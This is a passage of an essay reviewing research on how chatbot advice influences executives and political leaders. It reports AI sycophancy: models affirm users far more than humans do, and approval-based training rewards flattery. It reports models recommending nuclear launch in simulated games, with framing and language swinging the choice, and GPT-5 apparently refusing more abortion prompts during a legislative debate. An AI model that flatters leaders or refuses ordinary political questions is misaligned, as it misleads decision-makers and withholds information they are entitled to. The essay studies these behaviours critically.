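*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs who, unlike the participants in the experiments above, had to live with the consequences of large decisions. The researchers randomly gave some of them access to a GPT-4 business assistant over five months, then compared the firms' revenues and profits.

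The published version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no clear average effect from giving entrepreneurs an AI assistant, but the effect differed between strong and weak businesses. Entrepreneurs who had been performing poorly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who had been performing well may have gained more than 15%. An earlier version put the weaker group's loss at about 8%.

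Strong and weak performers asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they chose to act on. For example, a chatbot might suggest both cutting prices and finding a new supplier. One owner might have the business judgment to see that a price cut would wipe out the profit margin, and look for a new supplier instead, while another might cut prices.

Giving randomly chosen participants access to an AI assistant provides stronger evidence of influence than a survey, because researchers can attribute the difference between the groups to the assistant. But if AI advice helps half of a group and harms the other half, the average may show little change, as if everyone had ignored the advice.

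The Kenyan owners ran their own firms, which makes them more like chief executives than the people solving puzzles at Wharton were. However, a small business owner can usually act on an idea the next day, while at a large company the finance department, board or lawyers may stop an idea, good or bad. The separate estimates for strong and weak businesses are also less certain than the overall result because each uses only part of the sample.

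### Models with a political slant

Chatbots' advice may be politically biased, so researchers have tested whether this affects users' opinions. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans in the United States talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral model. Users of the biased models were more likely to shift their opinions towards the model's bias, even when that bias conflicted with their party's usual view. On topics that conservatives tend to favour, Democrats became more supportive after using a conservative model and less supportive after using a liberal one.

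The effect was not universal. Republicans who used the conservative model did not differ significantly from those who used the neutral one, perhaps because many already agreed with the conservative model. Only about 6% of participants asked the model for its opinion, so a leader who asks a chatbot only for background could still absorb its slant.

The researchers had deliberately made these models biased. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) used existing models instead and also found that they influenced users' political attitudes, but it selected the most liberal and most conservative models available for each topic. A more neutral product would probably have a smaller effect. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a study by Rathje and colleagues that found that standard models did not affect attitudes to four highly polarised issues, although more explicitly sycophantic models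 sometimes did.

AI advice can be slanted on non-political questions too, and the slant can change when a company replaces its model. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension choices in South Korea, GPT-4 Turbo recommended more aggressive portfolios than GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. A chief executive who asks a chatbot for investment ideas might get more cautious advice to the same question after an update.

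### Whether seniority or expertise helps

Army cadets resemble future government decision-makers more closely than most experimental participants do. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

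The cadets were less prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, and their trust was better calibrated. West Point teaches cadets about AI and military decision-making, which may explain the result. But the academy also selects its students, and the participants volunteered, so the difference may have existed before their training. Cadets are also junior, with most yet to command anyone, and none of the participants was deciding whether to start a war.

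In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people were better at resisting wrong AI answers if they scored higher on a short intelligence test or enjoyed effortful thinking, and worse if they trusted AI more. Senior executives may well score highly on the test, but many also report considerable trust in AI, and these two traits would have opposite effects.

The executives in the Nvidia experiment changed their forecasts despite their high rank. Running a company doesn't make someone an expert on share prices, and leaders regularly decide matters outside their own field. A prime minister who used to be finance minister may know when to distrust a chatbot on bond yields but not on vaccines. Subject expertise therefore probably protects decision-makers more than seniority does, although the Kenyan results suggest that it mainly helps them choose which advice to follow.

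Experience with AI could make people better or worse at judging its advice. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly converged more after a chat, perhaps because they had learned to allow for its flattery. But Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A leader who has received good answers for a year may therefore be less prepared for a mistake.

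Rejecting AI advice can also be a serious mistake. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Training officers only to distrust machines would make such errors more likely.

### Whether talking to colleagues corrects it

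People often cite the Nvidia experiment when they advise leaders to discuss AI's answers with colleagues. Parra-Moyano and colleagues also recommend combining AI input with human dialogue. The advice is sensible, but the experiment didn't test it. Participants either held a discussion or used ChatGPT, so the experiment did not show that discussion can undo ChatGPT's effect.

A direct test would have executives consult a chatbot, record their new forecasts and then talk to colleagues. The order could matter because, if everyone had already asked ChatGPT, the group might begin with a shared optimism that nobody questioned. A chair could reduce this risk by asking for written estimates before anyone consults a chatbot.

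Colleagues also have to be willing to disagree. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, human advisers openly challenged the other person's plan in only 3% of conversations, and ChatGPT never did. Human advisers affirmed the plan in 47% of conversations, compared with 87% for ChatGPT, but had no more detectable effect on donations. A finance minister defending a budget has much more reason to argue than strangers discussing a gift.

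A leader's use of AI might change what human advisers say. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, this could happen when an adviser can predict a chatbot's answer but doesn't know whether the leader will ask for it.

Suppose a prime minister and a finance minister both expect a cut in fuel duty to cost £1 billion, while a chatbot's estimate is £1.4 billion. The prime minister would average their own estimate, the minister's and the chatbot's. The minister thinks there is an even chance that the prime minister will consult the chatbot, and wants the final estimate to be as close as possible to £1 billion.

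If the minister honestly says £1 billion, the prime minister will settle on £1 billion without the chatbot and about £1.13 billion with it. In the model, the minister does better on average by understating the figure as about £880 million, to offset a consultation that may never happen. The prime minister then settles on about £940 million without the chatbot and £1.09 billion with it.

If the minister knew for certain whether the prime minister had asked for AI advice, the minister could choose a figure that brought the final estimate to exactly £1 billion. That would help the prime minister if £1 billion were the true cost, but if it were only what the minister wanted the prime minister to believe, disclosing the consultation would make the prime minister easier to steer. In this model, the prime minister is assumed to take the minister's figure at face value. A leader who asked how the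 minister had arrived at £880 million might uncover the adjustment.

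## How language models behave as advisers

Experiments on decision-makers show how far they follow a chatbot's advice. Researchers have separately tested whether the advice is worth following by giving problems directly to the models.

### Ranking strategies and ventures

Strategic advice is hard to grade, because a strategy may take years to succeed or fail and nobody learns how the rejected options would have turned out. In 2024 Doshi and colleagues instead compared language models' evaluations of business models with those of human experts. *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026) summarises their finding that the language models' evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but the combined rankings tended to resemble the experts'. Combining evaluations helps because random errors cancel out. A chief executive who asks once gets a single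 evaluation that may be erratic, and few would ask twenty times and average the answers.

Agreement with experts is also a loose standard, because experts can disagree widely with each other. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports an average correlation of only 0.158 between pairs of its 16 expert raters, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. A language model's scores correlated at 0.715 with the experts' average.

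A more recent study, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), had models and people rank business ventures before anyone knew how the ventures would do, then compared the rankings with the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the results, and the GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71. Three investors with MBAs scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and an online crowd scored 0.19. Three investors are too few to represent a profession, but the models' lead is large, and these models are no longer the newest. The task suited the models, though, because someone had already drawn up the list of ventures.

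### What good forecasting implies about good advice

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human ones. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with one of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was 20 points in spring 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result against superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

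Plans usually depend on predictions. A prime minister planning next year's budget around cheaper oil can ask a model how likely that is, and should take the answer about as seriously as a professional's.

A leader needs more than an accurate forecast to make a decision. If a model correctly gives petrol a 70% chance of being cheaper by spring, a prime minister deciding whether to cut fuel duty still needs to know how prices would move with the cut and without it, and only one of those two forecasts can ever be tested. Choosing between helping drivers and spending the same billion pounds on buses is also a matter of values. In a forecasting tournament, somebody else has already chosen the question, worded it precisely and set a deadline. Forecasting bots also often combine several forecasts, whereas a leader usually gets one answer, often after hinting at the answer they want.

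Tests that are more like advising give mixed results. Faculty at the US Army War College gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the college's oral comprehensive exam in February 2026, and all four passed, according to War Room, the college's online journal. The college's account of the exam suggests that asking good questions may matter more than giving correct answers.

The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which works on conflict resolution, reached a harsher verdict. It gave six chatbots three scenarios from its work in Mexico, Sudan and Syria and scored their advice on ten dimensions. IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reports an average score of 37.1 out of 100, up from 26.7 a year earlier, with no chatbot reaching the pass mark of 50. ChatGPT scored highest, at 47.0, and Gemini was the only one whose score fell.

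IFIT's *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities* explains the scoring in a related 2025 study. Reviewers gave ten points for a "strong yes" on each dimension, five for a "yes", none for a "no" and minus five for a "strong no", so an answer that was adequate on every dimension and outstanding on none would score 50. IFIT chose the standards, so the scores measure how closely chatbots follow IFIT's idea of good practice. Even so, a model can match professional forecasters but fall well short of a professional adviser's standards.

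### Why a chatbot tends to agree

Sycophancy can come from the way developers train models on people's approval. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those picks, then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score highly with the second model. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two equally good answers 55% of the time. The second model then learns to score agreeable answers slightly higher. Because training pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores higher, it can end up favouring agreeable answers much more strongly than the raters did.

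Training a language model on approval from ordinary users can make it more sycophantic. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it noticeably more flattering. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own. Participants who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted the model more. So a leader can't easily detect flattery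 by how good the advice seems, and a company that trains models on users' ratings may be rewarding flattery.

The participants were ordinary people, and a quarrel with a friend differs from a dispute with a finance minister. But in both cases the chatbot gets only one side of the story. If a prime minister describes a cabinet row to ChatGPT, the finance minister isn't there to correct the account.

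Newer models may be less sycophantic in some settings. In the two-week experiment by Jain and colleagues, a memory profile made three models more agreeable but had no significant effect on GPT 5.1.

### The same question, a different answer

In South Korea, politicians got contrary answers from Gemini when they asked it different questions. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, Carnegie Endowment, August 2026) explains that identical questions can also get different answers, partly because of chance and stored memory. Companies also adjust their models, sometimes without announcing it, and two products built on the same model may use different filters. Many answers leave no lasting public record, so nobody can later check what a chatbot would have told a minister at a given time.

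Metaxa and Engler help run AI Watchman, a project that puts the same queries to models every week. Its preliminary results suggest that GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion in September 2025, while Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication, and returned to normal a week later. The timing may be a coincidence, and Metaxa and Engler accept that such data can't prove a cause. Still, GPT-5 could have refused to answer a legislator's question during the debate, then answered the same question from a colleague the following week.

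In a controlled test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put every prompt to eight models five times, shuffling the order of the options. In scenarios about escalating a crisis, a model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of prompts, and at least four agreed on 67%. On the remaining third, a leader who asked once could easily have received an answer that the model would not usually give.

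The language of the question can matter even more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a fictional nuclear power on the last move of a game against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. Touchent told the models that their leadership expected to win, and didn't mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each version 30 times. The table shows how often four of the models recommended a launch, as a percentage of runs, first in English and then in Japanese.

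| Model | Losing badly | Level | Winning easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 → 43 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 → 90 | 93 → 17 | 40 → 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 53 → 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 97 |

Telling a model which language to reason in can change its recommendation, which few prime ministers would expect. In a scenario where one side was winning easily and had no need to launch, an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised Claude Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to 93%. With the same English prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%.

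Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refuse to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. The percentages are evidence that a detail irrelevant to the merits can reverse a model's advice, but because of this framing they don't indicate what a model would tell a real president.

Newer models remain sensitive to framing. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, took part in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion, and emphasising norms strongly reduced escalation.

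Leaders can also use this sensitivity to get better advice. IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI's Main Weaknesses* (2025) reports that chatbots gave better answers when the prompt included a few extra sentences telling them to follow basic conflict-resolution practices before advising. But a leader with no experience of peace talks may not know what to add.

### Which models recommend force

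The largest published test of foreign-policy advice comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) had experts write 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. They inserted different countries into the scenarios to produce 66,473 multiple-choice questions, which they put to seven models in late 2024.

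In CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17% of the time and a small Llama 3.1 model about 45% when the only choice was whether to use it. Three models recommended force more than half the time when advising the United States or Britain, but none did so for China, India or Russia. Two governments that consult the same chatbot may therefore get different advice about using force.

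Adding a middle option, such as a threat, made some models less extreme. Gemini 1.5 Pro was among the more escalatory models when it had two choices but not when it had three. An aide who drafts the options therefore influences the model's advice.

These scenarios have no answer key, so a model that recommends force more often isn't necessarily a worse adviser. All seven models are also obsolete. The published version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), adds DeepSeek V3, which was among the more escalatory models but is also old.

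The nuclear benchmark by the same CSIS team is a partial update that tests models such as GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its 151 scenarios yielded about 380,000 responses. In escalation scenarios, the share of responses recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these responses recommended threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9% of its responses, but it also most often recommended no escalation, in 58%.

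### Playing a leader and advising one

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

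GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every game without a deadline, but won 75% of its games with one. Its median peak on the escalation scale also rose from 175 (around nuclear posturing) to 900 (beyond a threat of all-out nuclear attack). Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a random "accident" in the game made its chosen action more extreme.

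A serious objection to using Payne's results here is that his models acted as leaders rather than advising them. They had a rival to beat and a character to play, and nobody could reject what they proposed. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and notes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

The two nuclear studies look less far apart once the number of decisions is taken into account. Payne's games had about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the highest rate in the benchmark, the chance of at least one use in a game would be:

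1 − (1 − 0.019)³¹ ≈ 45%

That is about half of what Payne observed. The rest could come from the role, the competition, the accidents or the way each escalation provoked another. The calculation also applies to real advice. A president might consult a chatbot thirty times in a long crisis, which would make a rare recommendation fairly likely to appear at least once, though the president, unlike the simulated leaders, could ignore it.

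Some of the escalation probably comes from the scenarios rather than the models. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), human participants also chose more severe actions in the second round of a geopolitical simulation than in the first. On political decisions, most of the models, like the human participants, preferred diplomacy and coordination.

### Fashionable advice for everyone

Researchers led by Esade Business School in Barcelona asked language models for guidance on workplace problems and found that the answers followed current buzzwords more than the details of the case. They called this "trendslop" in a 2026 *Harvard Business Review* article and compared the models to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant", according to Fortune (2026). IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI* reports that the researchers queried GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok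 and other models tens of thousands of times and got nearly identical recommendations whatever the industry, context or amount of detail.

That headline goes beyond the evidence, because researchers, rather than chief executives, asked the questions. But the finding provides missing support for the argument about shared advisers, which depends on answers staying similar even when leaders ask different questions.

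*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of how similarly language models answer identical questions. The researchers gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and scored how close the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. For the 25 models they report in detail, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

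Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute what these scores mean. Two answers to the same question share a topic and a format, so they will look alike even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Neither team collected answers from people, who might also repeat one another.

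Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models compared it to a river in 80.5% of 750 answers. Writing a metaphor is very different from recommending an industrial policy, so this result may not apply to policy advice. Changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, which supports the idea that a leader can get suggestions beyond the standard list by asking for something else.

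Consulting a second model, as Bryson advises, helps on some subjects more than others. In the nuclear benchmark, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed significantly on escalation. No pair differed significantly on whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons, though that test had only 25 scenarios and could have missed small differences. Choosing models from different countries doesn't guarantee different answers either. In July 2026, Russia Matters asked chatbots from five countries nine questions about the war in Ukraine, and all but one chatbot dated its start to 2022, a date disputed by people who study the war.

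### How small shifts add up

Similar advice can matter even if each leader gives it little weight. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 companies in one industry each forecast demand before deciding how many factories to build. Each company's own forecast is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. The errors are independent, with some forecasts too high and others too low, so the industry's average forecast is typically wrong by only 1 point.

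Now every company consults the same chatbot, whose forecast is also typically wrong by 10 points, and gives it a weight of advice of 0.2. The typical errors become:

one company: √((0.8 × 10)² + (0.2 × 10)²) ≈ 8.2 points

industry average: √((0.8 × 10)² ÷ 100 + (0.2 × 10)²) ≈ 2.2 points

Each company's forecasts have become more accurate, but the industry's combined forecast has become less accurate, because the companies' own errors still cancel out while the chatbot's error is the same everywhere. If the chatbot's forecasts are too optimistic one year, a hundred boards will all approve slightly too much building, and none of them will find anything wrong with its own decision. Each board will also have good reason to keep using the chatbot, because its company's forecasts have improved.

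A more accurate chatbot would remove the problem. If its forecast were typically wrong by only 2 points, the industry's error would fall to about 0.9, lower than without any AI. The danger therefore comes from shared mistakes, and a model that forecasts as well as professionals should make fewer of them. A better model would help less with strategy, because even a sensible plan to stand out from competitors stops working if they adopt it too.

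When many leaders follow the same advice from a language model, the effect matters most where the outcome depends on their combined actions, as with factory capacity, bank lending, tariffs or an arms race. Many other decisions don't combine in this way. If a hundred mayors follow the same mediocre advice on bus timetables, each city gets a slightly worse timetable, but this doesn't cause a larger crisis.

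### Agreement and fixed leanings

A model that agrees with leaders seldom changes their decisions, but it may make them more confident in decisions they have already made. A model with fixed leanings disagrees with every leader who leans the other way, so it can move many leaders slightly in the same direction.

The same model can respond differently depending on what the user reveals. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, ChatGPT's tendency to favour giving everything away largely disappeared once people discussed their plans with it.

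Leaders therefore have to choose whether to tell the model their own view. A minister who explains her view gets advice that fits her situation, but it may be flattering. If she asks neutrally, she avoids the flattery but gets the model's default answer, which her counterparts in other governments may also be getting. Kristersson's habit of asking whether to think the complete opposite reduces both problems, because it starts from his own view and tells the chatbot to disagree, but it works only for a leader who already has a view.
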